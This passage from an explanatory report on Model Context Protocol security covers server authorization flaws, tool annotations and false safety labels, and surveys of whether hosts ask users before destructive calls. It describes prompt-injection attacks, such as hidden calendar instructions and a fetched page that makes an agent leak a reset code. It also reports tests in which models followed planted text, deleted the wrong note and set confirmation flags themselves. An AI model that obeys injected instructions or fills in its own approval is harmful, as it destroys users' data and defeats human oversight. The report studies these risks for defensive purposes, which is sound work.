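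Suppose an employee sets up this server so that an assistant can post project updates. If another program can reach the server, it can send the same kind of tool call, and the server will post its message from the employee's account. The other program doesn't need the token. Slack receives a valid token either way, so it can't distinguish this message from one the assistant sent.

The employee agreed to let one application use the account, but the server recorded only that it had access to Slack, not which application the permission was for. It therefore lets any caller use the account. Slack's logs will show the message as coming from the employee, who never agreed to it. If the employee revokes the token to stop the other program, the assistant loses access too.

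To keep actions tied to consent, the server has to identify the caller on every request and use only the access granted to that caller. MCP covers the first step when authorization is on. The client must attach its token to each request, and the Model Context Protocol security guide forbids servers from treating a session, a stored record of an earlier connection, as proof of identity. On the second step, Huang and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't dictate how a server ties stored permissions to particular callers.

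They analysed the published code of 6,137 server projects to find out how common the problem is. Their software traced the path from each tool call to sensitive operations, such as reading a file or running a command, and looked for an authorization check along the way. When they couldn't tell from the code alone, they ran the tool. They classified 2,846 projects, or 46.4%, as insecure.

That figure covers more than servers that authorize once and then serve everyone. The paper's breakdown includes 1,279 cases with no authorization check, 242 in which the server checked once and reused the result, and 1,639 in which it made checks while running that were incomplete or relied on stored information. These numbers add up to more than 2,846, so some projects must fall into more than one group. The researchers rated 34.8% of projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars as secure, compared with 48.1%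 of those with 50 or fewer.

The study can't show what share of live remote servers is at risk, because published projects include local servers, which often have only one caller, the host that started them. A missing check on a local server is dangerous mainly when someone makes the server reachable over a network. But in a separate look at 87 popular MCP-related projects, the researchers found eight with authentication problems that could let an outsider run commands on the server.

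Huang and colleagues blame the developers of these servers, not the MCP specification. A developer can follow the specification and avoid the problem. But authorization is optional, so a developer can also conform without checking the caller at all.

Their proposed fix is to create a separate session when a client first connects, tie the user's token and the client's identity to it, and check every later call against it. MCP has had no protocol sessions since July 2026, so a server on the new version must identify the caller from the token in each request. The example request in Model Context Protocol (2026) also includes information about the client, but the client supplies this itself, so it doesn't prove the client's identity.

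### The argument over making authorization optional

Some servers have nothing to protect. Stack Overflow (2026) gives the example of remote servers that only let agents read documentation. If anyone can already read that documentation on a website, a login would make users open a browser and create an account to get the same information.

Authorization also takes work to set up. The example server in Model Context Protocol's *Understanding Authorization in MCP* has only two tools, which add and multiply numbers. To protect it, the developer has to run a separate authorization server, define a scope, configure the audience, set rules for registering clients and write code that checks tokens. The tutorial warns that some of its settings are unsuitable for real use, so a production server needs more work. If MCP had required all this of every remote server from the start, many hobbyists and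 small teams would probably not have built one.

But documentation servers are a minority, according to Stack Overflow, and most MCP servers let agents take actions, so they need to check who is calling. The tutorial strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle personal data or need a record of who did what. An operator who ignores this advice saves some effort, but much of the risk falls on other people, such as the customers whose details were in the exposed database.

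MCP was designed first for local servers, which the operating system shields from outsiders. Developers can now put a server on the web with very little effort, and nothing in that process requires them to add a login. Padilla argues that this, more than carelessness, explains why some servers lack one. He compares the situation to Elasticsearch and Redis, two data storage programs that originally accepted connections from anyone by default and later needed a large clean-up.

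Padilla proposes that SDKs turn OAuth on by default for remote servers, and that the specification require developers to switch it off explicitly. This seems better than the present arrangement, because a company that forgot about access control would end up with a closed server instead of an open one, while the operator of a documentation server would only have to change a setting to leave it open. Developers would still have to set up OAuth, but a hosting platform can do much of that work, as Smithery's gateway does.

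A stricter default wouldn't make the logins secure, as the 119 servers with flawed OAuth show. It would also make servers harder for outsiders to inspect. Sohail couldn't read the tool descriptions on 63 of the 76 reachable servers because they required authentication, and a company that wants to check a server for malicious instructions before connecting its agents has the same problem. Sohail suggests a signed log of tool descriptions that anyone could read without logging in, but presents it as an idea that still needs to be worked out.

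## Labels that tell an application how risky a tool is

Even when a server checks every caller, an agent with a valid token can request an action the user would regret. The host can hold the call before sending it, but it can't see the server's code, so it has to assess the call's risk from the server's tool list. The list can include tool annotations, which are labels the server puts on a tool, for example to mark it as read-only.

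### Four hints and their defaults

MCP has had tool annotations since its March 2025 version. One is a display title, and the other four are true-or-false labels about risk. The names of these four end in "Hint" because nothing guarantees they are accurate. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the official C# SDK, defines each one and the value a client should assume if it is missing.

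| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if missing | What a host might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can do more than add data, such as delete it | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
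| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that aren't read-only.

Every default is the more cautious of the two values. If a developer forgets the labels, the user should get some unnecessary prompts instead of an unannounced deletion. But this works only if the host's code applies the defaults, because a server that omits `destructiveHint` sends nothing in its place. The Model Context Protocol project's post *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (March 2026) acknowledges that many servers have no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

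MCP also uses "destructive" more narrowly than people ordinarily do, contrasting destructive changes with additive ones. An email adds a message and a payment adds a transaction, so a developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false for both, although neither is easy to undo. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how servers and hosts handle dangerous calls, counts sending, publishing and paying as destructive. A host that warns only about tools labelled destructive could allow a payment without a warning, even though the developer followed MCP's definition.

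### A file-deleting tool with honest, missing and false labels

Suppose the company file server offers a tool called `delete_file`, and a user asks the assistant to clear out old drafts. Nuxt, a framework for building websites, publishes an example that accurately labels a delete tool as not read-only, destructive, idempotent and closed-world. With these labels, a host can show the user which drafts the assistant is about to delete and wait for approval. If the connection then fails, the host can repeat the call, because deleting the same file twice has the same result as deleting it once.

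If the developer adds no labels, a host that applies the defaults still asks the user before deleting a file. It also shouldn't retry automatically, and it has to assume the tool's output may contain text from strangers. The server's `list_files` tool has no labels either, so the user gets the same warning for listing files as for deleting them. On a host that ignores the defaults, `delete_file` may run without any warning.

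A false label can remove the warning even on a host that applies the defaults. If a dishonest developer marks `delete_file` as read-only, a host that skips confirmation for read-only tools will run it without asking the user. MCP doesn't check labels against the code. It instead requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Each client decides which servers to trust, and most trust any server the user installs, according to the Model Context Protocol post. Those clients would accept the dishonest developer's labels once the user installed the server.

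A dishonest developer gains by labeling a dangerous tool as safe, but has little reason to exaggerate a tool's risk. A host can therefore accept any server's label when it calls for more caution, and needs to trust the server only when the label would remove a safeguard.

### The dispute over hints nobody can verify

MCP's designers saw this problem when they reviewed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked how a client could use a flag known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title.

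The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, make clients distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much to trust them based on what it knows about the server. A company that runs its own servers could still use the labels to let read-only tools run without approval but require it for destructive ones, while treating the labels on an unfamiliar server as information at best. The Model Context Protocol project says few clients make this distinction in practice.

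The compromise rule is less strict than the word MUST implies, because it requires clients to consider annotations untrusted but doesn't specify what they should then do. Under the more specific wording on the Model Context Protocol page for the C# SDK, clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. A host that followed this literally would treat every tool on such a server as unlabelled, which is close to what Hosmer wanted.

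Hosmer's position on titles also deserves more weight than the project gives it. The post argues that a title is useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is a bad display name. But if a host shows that name when it asks for approval, a user may agree to "Tidy folder" without realising that the tool deletes files. The approval step then depends on text written by the developer it is supposed to guard against.

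### Why risk depends on the combination of tools

Each label describes a single tool, so even accurate labels can fail to show the risk of an attack that needs several. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. If an agent with all three capabilities reads an attacker's email or web page, the attacker can use it to instruct the agent to find private data and send it out.

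The Model Context Protocol post describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through an MCP calendar server and also had a tool that could run code on the user's machine. The code tool was the most dangerous part, and it would have been just as dangerous built into the host. MCP makes it easier to combine tools this way, because users routinely connect several servers in one session. The calendar server's developer can't know which other tools the agent will have.

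A host that approves each tool separately can miss the danger of using them together. Suppose an agent has one tool that searches the user's email and another that fetches web pages. Both only read, so `readOnlyHint: true` is accurate for both, and the host lets them run without asking. A fetched page contains instructions to find a password reset email and then open a web address containing the reset code. When the agent follows them, its second fetch sends the code to the attacker, although neither tool has changed any data.

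`openWorldHint` helps a little here. If a session uses both a closed-world tool that reads company data and an open-world tool, the host could ask for approval before the open-world tool runs again. But the same label covers both receiving untrusted content and sending data out, and none of the four hints identifies private data. The label's meaning also depends on where the server runs, since "external" could mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine.

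A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested separate labels for the three capabilities. Once an agent had read untrusted content, the software running it would either block any action that could send data out or require a person to approve it. This rule would take account of risk across the whole session, but it would still depend on servers labelling their tools correctly.

### What 98,291 tools declare

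In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted how often developers use the four hints. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list from each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They didn't call any of the tools.

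Of all tools, 74.0% have at least one of the four hints and 65.8% have `destructiveHint`. Most of the tools with `destructiveHint` are also labelled read-only, which makes that hint irrelevant. Only 12.9% of all tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, and only 3.1% are labelled destructive.

`destructiveHint` defaults to true, so the developer of a deletion tool can leave the label out and a careful host will still treat the tool as destructive. The 3.1% is therefore not an estimate of how many tools can destroy data. Only `destructiveHint: false` changes a careful host's behaviour, by removing a warning. About three quarters of the labels that apply have this value, and a host should drop the warning only if it trusts the server.

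A single publisher, listed as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, accounts for many of these labels. It runs 1,274 of the servers that responded and offers 44,227 tools, 45.0% of the total, and every one of them has all four hints. Leaving this publisher out changes most of the results:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the four hints | 74.0% | 52.8% |
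| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| `destructiveHint` on a tool also labelled read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| `destructiveHint` where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Labelled destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The combination in the fourth row is this publisher's template. Excluding its tools, the most common pattern is no hints at all, found in 47.2% of tools. The figures for labels that apply hardly change, so they are a better guide to the registry as a whole.

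Some developers label their tools individually. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of labels. The census can't show whether those labels are correct, and it probably underrepresents servers that require a login. None of the servers that responded refused the request for lack of credentials, whereas about 30% of the live servers in Zhou and colleagues' May study required OAuth. Some servers that require a login may be among the 4,318 that Trofimov and Novikov couldn't connect to, but they didn't classify those failures.

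The census also leaves out servers that run only on the user's machine. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of these from the registry's 7,258 active ones published through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript programs. Afsar tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs, and 195 worked. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In a hand-picked group of reference and popular servers, the figure was 41.5%, so studies of well-known servers overstate how common labelling is.

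Of the 194 working servers in Afsar's random sample that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. This suggests developers usually decide about annotations once for the whole server. Servers without annotations are the worst case for a host that follows the defaults, because all of the servers' tools look equally dangerous.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found an even lower rate, with annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). The estimates vary too much to give a single rate for MCP, but in each of the three studies at least a quarter of the tools had no labels.

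For more than a year, developers who copied MCP's own examples could easily miss tool annotations. The project's "Everything" server, which demonstrates what MCP can do, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the maintainers merged a change by Ola Hungerford. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) describes the change as making the server a complete reference for developers.

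### When a tool's description doesn't match its code

Nobody has published a comparable check of whether annotations are accurate. The nearest evidence comes from *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers with the written descriptions that models use to choose tools.

For each tool, their software collected the main function and the project's own code that it relied on. It then asked a language model whether the tool's description was consistent with the code and, separately, whether it was inconsistent, because models tend to go along with the way a question is framed. If the two answers conflicted, the software used a third prompt to decide. The researchers found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%) and at least one mismatch in 35% of the servers.

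They also checked 400 results by hand: 200 tools the software had flagged as mismatches and 200 it had not. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the others were mismatches the software had missed. If those error rates hold for the whole dataset, the true number of mismatches is probably somewhat higher than 1,907, because the software cleared far more tools than it flagged.

Some of the cases bear directly on what a user would want to approve:

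- The description of a tool for placing orders on a financial exchange promised that the user would have to approve each order, but the code submitted orders without asking.
- A tool described as converting PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside service.
- A tool for saving generated code to a file also changed the file's permissions.

The most common problem, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that included things the code didn't do. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, made up 24.8%. Shi and colleagues point out that many mismatches probably involve no attacker. A developer may change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a planned feature that was never written.

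These results don't measure how many annotations are false. Developers set `readOnlyHint` by choosing from fixed values, which may be easier to get right than writing a paragraph of text. But annotations can go out of date in the same way, for example when a tool that once only searched files starts saving a history of searches. MCP's rule about trusted servers offers little protection against this, because a company can have good reason to trust a developer's intentions and still receive a wrong label.

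### Proposals for richer labels

In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol project listed five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The project set up a Tool Annotations Interest Group to consider such proposals together, since labels that look harmless separately can affect each other. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, names Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as its facilitators. The other six members came from GitHub, Microsoft, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The group can recommend changes but can't make them, and its charter lists four proposals for discussion, all of them drafts at the time:

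| Proposal | Subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | Checks before a call runs | Morrow |
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity of data | Morrow and Reichel |
| SEP-1984 | A broader set of tool annotations | GitHub user sambhav |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | GitHub user ProductOfAmerica |

SEP-1913 is the proposal most relevant to the lethal trifecta. It is based on gaps that GitHub and OpenAI found when running MCP in their own products. According to a summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, SEP-1913 would let servers label the results of a call as well as the tool itself. The new labels would include `sensitiveHint`, `privateHint` and `maliciousActivityHint`, and sensitivity markers would stay with the data as the agent moved between tools.

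Suppose a search of the user's mailbox returns a contract from a colleague and an advertisement from a stranger. Today both come from one tool with one set of labels. Under SEP-1913 the server could label each message separately, so a host could restrict outgoing messages only after the agent had read the contract. This would help most when the server is trustworthy but some of its content isn't, because an untrustworthy server could leave the labels off.

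SEP-1862 addresses a different weakness. An annotation describes a tool rather than a particular call. If one tool can either read or delete a file depending on its inputs, its developer has to label it for the worst case, and users get a warning even when the call would only read the file. With a check before the call, the host could get labels that fit that call.

More labels also mean more work for developers, many of whom don't use the existing four. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft of SEP-1984 that it wasn't clear what a client would do differently if it received the new labels. The project now suggests asking that question about every proposal. It also encourages companies that run both the client and the server to try new labels in a private metadata field first, although other companies' clients won't recognise them.

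A member of the group has written trial software for SEP-1913. The change request from kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, includes labels for health, financial and login data, for where data comes from and goes to, and for how severe an action's outcome could be. The group's repository was still small in June, with two open issues (Ecosyste.ms, *experimental-ext-tool-annotations*, 2026). In late November the Model Context Protocol charter still described six annotation proposals as pending and listed whether MCP should standardise more labels as an open question. Under the project's rules, a proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant.

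### Why guarantees belong in enforced controls

The Model Context Protocol project distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. It argues that if a label is useful only when it is true, it is a contract and belongs in the authorization system, the connection or the software that runs the agent. An agent in a sandbox without network access can't send data out, however its tools are labelled. If the file server checks scopes properly, an agent whose token lacks the `files:delete` scope can't delete a file, even if `delete_file` is labelled read-only.

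Trofimov and Novikov reach a similar conclusion from failures that involve no attacker. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Retrying may pay the invoice twice, but not retrying may leave it unpaid. `idempotentHint: false` marks the tool as unsafe to retry, but the host still can't tell whether the payment went through. To solve this, the payment service needs either to offer a way to look up the outcome or to accept an identifier that lets it recognise a retry as the same payment.

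A tool can offer either of these today, but MCP's annotations have no standard way to declare them, so developers have to learn how each tool does it. The researchers describe eight kinds of failure, including duplicate payments and bookings that remain after the agent abandons a trip. For each one, they found that the four hints can't fully express what a host would need to prevent it.

Enforced controls have limits too. A sandbox on the user's computer can't stop a remote server from deleting files in its own storage, so protection there depends on scopes and on the server's code. Cutting off the network would prevent data theft but also online research. Labels can help a company apply such controls selectively, for example by blocking open-world tools only in sessions that have accessed private data. If a label is wrong, the control may not apply when it should, so the company needs evidence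 besides the label.

Developers of autonomous agents often think confirmation prompts slow agents down and rely on sandboxes instead, while large companies want more annotations than the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has. In its security work, the MCP project leaves the design of annotations to the interest group and treats interceptors as the main place to enforce security decisions while an agent runs. Interceptors are components that can check messages between clients and servers.

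## Whether a person is asked before a destructive action

Access tokens limit what an agent can reach, and labels describe what a tool might do, but neither lets a person decide whether a particular call goes ahead. The Model Context Protocol specification addresses this in one sentence, which recommends, with a SHOULD, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The large July 2026 revision left that sentence unchanged from the November 2025 version.

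Under the specification, applications SHOULD show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. Clients SHOULD also show the user a tool's inputs before sending a call, so that the user has a chance to notice private data before it is sent. What counts as the ability to deny a call is open to interpretation. A host that shows a dialog before every call clearly provides it, while one that only lets the user switch off a whole server provides it in advance, before anyone knows what the agent will try to do.

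### Two places to ask

Suppose a user asks an assistant to free up space on a database server, and the model issues a call to delete a database called `customers_old`. The host can hold the call and prompt the user for confirmation before sending it to the server. If it doesn't, the server can request confirmation through elicitation after receiving the call. The host has access to the conversation, so its prompt can show that the user never mentioned this database, while the server can check the database and report how many records the deletion would destroy.

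MCP has stricter rules for questions from a server, which it calls elicitation, than for questions from the host. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires a client that supports elicitation to make clear which server is asking and to offer clear ways to decline and cancel. The user can accept, decline, or close the dialog without choosing, and the client reports which of these happened. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard that lets an agent ask a user questions, bases its elicitation on MCP's July 2026 text and has the same requirement. These rules apply only to hosts that choose to support elicitation.

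Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the host displays a short form, and the user can check the answers before sending them. Barbettini and Dawson proposed URL mode for passwords, payments and logins to other services. In this mode, the host shows the user the address of a web page and opens the page if the user consents. The server's operator then deals with the user directly.

In form mode, the server receives the word `accept` from the client and must rely on the client to have obtained it from a person. In URL mode, `accept` shows only that the user agreed to open a web page the operator controls, so the server still has to check what the user did there. The page can provide better evidence that a person made the choice, for example by requiring the user to log in.

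### How the July 2026 release changed elicitation

Until July 2026, a server that needed an answer sent the client its own request while the original call was still waiting. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a page for users of the official Python SDK, describes this as calling back. Calling back required an open connection, which is awkward for a company running many interchangeable copies of a server. Supabase, whose MCP server keeps no record between requests, had long planned to support elicitation but couldn't easily do so, its head of product said in the Model Context Protocol release announcement.

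When the request to delete `customers_old` arrives, the server now ends the call instead of pausing it, and returns a result marked `input_required` that contains the question. The result can also include a string, `requestState`, that holds whatever the server will need later. The host asks the user, and the client sends the whole call again with the answer and the unchanged string. Any copy of the server can then finish processing the request.

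Because the string passes through the client, someone could tamper with it. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker controlled it, and to protect it from changes if it affects what the server will allow. Servers SHOULD also tie it to one user and one original request, and give it a short expiry. Otherwise, someone might attach the approval for deleting `customers_old` to a call that deletes `customers`. These measures don't guarantee that an approval works only once, which matters more for a payment than for a deletion. A server that needs that guarantee has to enforce it separately.

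A client declares on each request whether it supports elicitation, and a server MUST NOT send a question to a client that hasn't declared support. Under the July version of the Model Context Protocol specification, a server MUST return an error when a request requires a capability the client hasn't declared. Hefner and Roth (2025) proposed this rule in *Make MCP Stateless*. *When Neither Side Confirms*, a November 2026 study by Junwei Yao and four other researchers, describes the specification as silent on whether a server that can't ask should proceed or refuse, but the error rule partly addresses this.

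The rule applies only if a tool "requires" elicitation. If a developer has written the deletion tool to work with or without an answer, the tool arguably doesn't require elicitation, and the server can proceed. The rule therefore specifies how to refuse once a developer has decided that confirmation is essential, but it leaves that decision to the developer.

### A drop-database tool in four hosts

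The study's main example is a real server from the official registry with a tool for dropping (deleting) a database. The server uses elicitation to ask the user to confirm, but if the host doesn't support elicitation, it drops the database without asking. The outcome therefore depends on the host. The researchers traced the default settings of 41 open-source hosts, and the table applies their findings for four of them to this server, and to an imaginary version that refuses when it can't ask:

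| Host | Host prompts by default | Host relays the server's question | Real server | Version that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes | User is asked twice | User is asked twice |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | User is asked once, by the host | Host asks, then the server refuses anyway |
| Goose | No | Yes | User is asked once, by the server | User is asked once, by the server |
| Cline | No | No | Database is deleted without a question | Server refuses |

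LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel behave like Cline here. The Gemini CLI row shows why a developer might hesitate to make a server refuse. The user has already approved the deletion, but the server can't detect the approval, so it rejects the request.

Some developers have deliberately let actions go ahead without confirmation. One server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has confirmation rules, but by default it lets the action proceed when elicitation, the protocol's way for a server to ask the user a question, is unavailable. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", though many clients don't do this.

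### How 1,000 server projects handle destructive tools

To find out how common this is, the researchers started from the registry's 17,554 public projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript that were neither archived nor copies of other projects. They took the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 others at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,895 that might be destructive, leaving aside 100 that the researchers had used to develop it. Two AI models from different companies then read the code of 366 of these tools independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They classed 269 as destructive, and sorted those into five tiers by the confirmation each server requires before the tool runs:

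| Tier | What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Runs the tool, and doesn't label it destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool destructive, but runs it without asking | 20% |
| T2 | Runs the tool if the model supplies a confirmation, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
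| T4 | Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%) are therefore in T0 or T1, with no server-side confirmation. The split between the two tiers is much less certain, and T0's share could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

The researchers had to correct these estimates substantially because, when they listed every tool in 40 of the projects, they found that their program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. They added the missed tools to the estimate, which therefore depends heavily on those 40 projects. Leaving out any one of them moves the 90% only to between 87% and 91%, so the result doesn't depend on a single unusual server.

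The labels seem reliable, though the destructive label is a little broad. Two people checked 60 tools and agreed with the models' tier for 58. They felt sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and disagreed with the models on five of those. They judged all five actions reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools counted as destructive.

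A T2 confirmation may never reach the user, because the model can set the flag itself. In 135 of 160 test runs in which the user had asked for a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm=true` on its first call, before the server had asked for confirmation and without consulting anyone. A flag set this way adds no information to the call, which already shows that the model is trying to proceed.

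Only 36 of the 1,000 projects mention elicitation, and 19 use it by default before a destructive action, for 168 tools in all. Most of the developers who ask the user this way also wrote a way for the tool to run without an answer. When the host can't relay the question, 100 of the tools accept a flag from the model instead, 30 run anyway, and 38 refuse.

### What 41 open-source hosts do by default

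The 41 hosts are 25 applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 agent SDKs, which are libraries for building agents. The researchers favoured popular projects. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in each host after a fresh installation. A second agent, from another company, independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

By default, 32 of the 41 hosts have no approval step. They include all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, among them Cline, Open WebUI, n8n and Dify. Seven other applications prompt the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, decides whether to prompt based on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code uses a language model to judge each call. For the other 39 hosts, marking a tool as destructive doesn't change the default behavior, because they either prompt anyway or don't read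 the label.

A few of the 32 have narrower checks that miss an ordinary deletion. LobeHub, for instance, asks the user only about blacklisted shell commands and paths to files that hold credentials.

Leaving approval to the developer makes some sense for an SDK, because the developer knows whether the finished program will have a screen, or a user in front of it, and the library's author can't. Seven of the SDKs offer a dedicated approval option that is off by default, another five have a general hook that can run a check before each call, and the remaining four offer neither. A developer who follows an SDK's minimal example gets an agent that can delete things without asking, and may not realise they had a choice.

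The researchers also ran seven hosts against a test server with a tool called `delete_note`. The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without asking the user. Crush and Codex CLI, used interactively, showed a dialog first, and cancelling it stopped the call. The runs matched the reading of the code, except that the tested release of opencode didn't yet include the elicitation support found in its source.

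### Combining the two sides

A user is protected if either the host or the server asks for approval, so the researchers paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and weighted the tools to represent the sampled servers. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, nothing enforced human approval by default. Across all 41 hosts, the share was 74.9%. The host's prompt covered 31.9% of the application pairs, while servers reached a person in only 2.9%.

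The researchers then added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, and the share for applications fell to 47.5%. For the average to fall that far, the seven must require approval for almost every destructive call. The study classified them from their documentation, which is weaker evidence than their code, but the result suggests that the problem lies mainly in open-source software. The study weights every application equally, so if those seven have more users than most of the others, the share of users without an approval step is lower than 47.5%.

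These figures are also shares of pairs, not calls, and some of the tools may hardly ever run. They describe default settings, which an operator can tighten and a user can loosen by choosing "always allow".

The researchers recalculated the results under three changes. For the 25 applications, they found:

| Default | Destructive tools: no approval | Destructive tools: server refuses | Harmless tools: user is asked |
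|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Prompting for every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive would close most of the gap, because confirmation would no longer depend on the server requesting it. This rule also matches MCP's default for unlabelled tools. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools labelled read-only or non-destructive. Some of those labels may be accurate, because MCP defines "destructive" narrowly. Including the destructive tools that the program missed, the figure would be at least 10.6% across all hosts. A host could reduce it by skipping the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, but users would then see even more prompts.

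Users would already have to approve many calls to harmless tools. The "harmless tools" in the last column are those that the program flagged and the models then cleared, so they tend to have alarming names or descriptions. The study didn't measure prompts for ordinary tools, but since many servers label nothing, users would have to approve many of those calls as well. The benefit depends on whether people still read the prompts, which the study didn't test.

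Relaying elicitation in every host would achieve little at present, because so few tools ask. This calculation assumes that servers behave as they do now, but developers might use elicitation more if every host supported it. Currently, a tool that refuses to act without an answer stops working in most hosts. If every developer made their tools refuse in this way, 71.0% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal. Across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the call and the server would still refuse it in 14.4% of pairs, as with Gemini CLI.

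### How often models attempted a deletion nobody wanted

A missing approval step does harm only when a model attempts something the user doesn't want. The researchers tested this by asking agents to delete one note while the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. They ran five low-cost models through four SDKs, with 240 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs in which it deleted the other note |
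|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |

Four of the five models deleted the wrong note in 479 of their 960 runs. When the server only labelled its tool as destructive, all 180 attempts to delete the wrong note succeeded. When the server required a confirmation flag, the models set it themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts, even though the planted text didn't mention the flag. When the text did mention it, 172 of 175 attempts succeeded.

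The choice of SDK made little difference. Each one carried out the deletion in 105 to 126 of its 240 runs with the four models. The choice of model mattered far more. These were cheap models, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for the strongest ones. DeepSeek never carried out the deletion, but that doesn't guarantee it never would, because the test used four planted texts and an attacker can keep trying new ones.

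### Approval steps that exist but may be switched off

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, studied a much larger and less selective group of 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub, each with at least ten stars. They drew their categories from reading 50 applications, then had a language model classify the code of all 1,723. In a check of 30 random cases, the model was right 96.5% of the time.

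They found that 37.2% of the applications had an approval step that stopped the agent until the user approved, and 77.2% had an allow list, where the user chooses in advance which servers or tools the agent may use. The most common arrangement, at 40.0%, was an allow list and an activity log with no approval step. Another 20.0% had neither an allow list nor an approval step, so the model could run any connected tool, and in most of these the user could at best read about it afterwards.

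Chat programs differ in whether they ask the user before making a tool call. NextChat sends the call straight to the server and only logs it. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user can close only by allowing or cancelling the call, and it also has switches for each server and each tool.

The 37.2% is close to the 8 of 25 applications (32%) that prompt or decide by annotations in the study by Yao's group, but the two numbers measure different things. Majeed and colleagues checked whether an application's code contains an approval step, while Yao's group checked whether a call goes through one by default. The two studies also describe the desktop assistant 5ire differently. Majeed and colleagues cite it as an application that asks before each call, with the options always, never and once, while Yao's group lists it as having no approval step by default. The program may have changed between the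 versions they read, or the step may be a setting that is off by default.

Nearly a third of the 1,723 applications are developer tools or infrastructure that ordinary users don't operate, and a confirmation dialog would make little sense in some of them. The figure for assistants alone could therefore be higher than 37.2%, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

### Whether hosts or the protocol decide

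The evidence largely supports the claim that host defaults, more than the protocol, determine whether a destructive call runs unchecked. Every host in *When Neither Side Confirms* uses the same protocol, yet a call that waits for approval in Gemini CLI runs at once in Cline. 60.7% of application pairs lack approval, close to the 64% of applications that have no approval step. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, and nothing in MCP prevented its developers from replacing the approval prompt with a language model's judgement.

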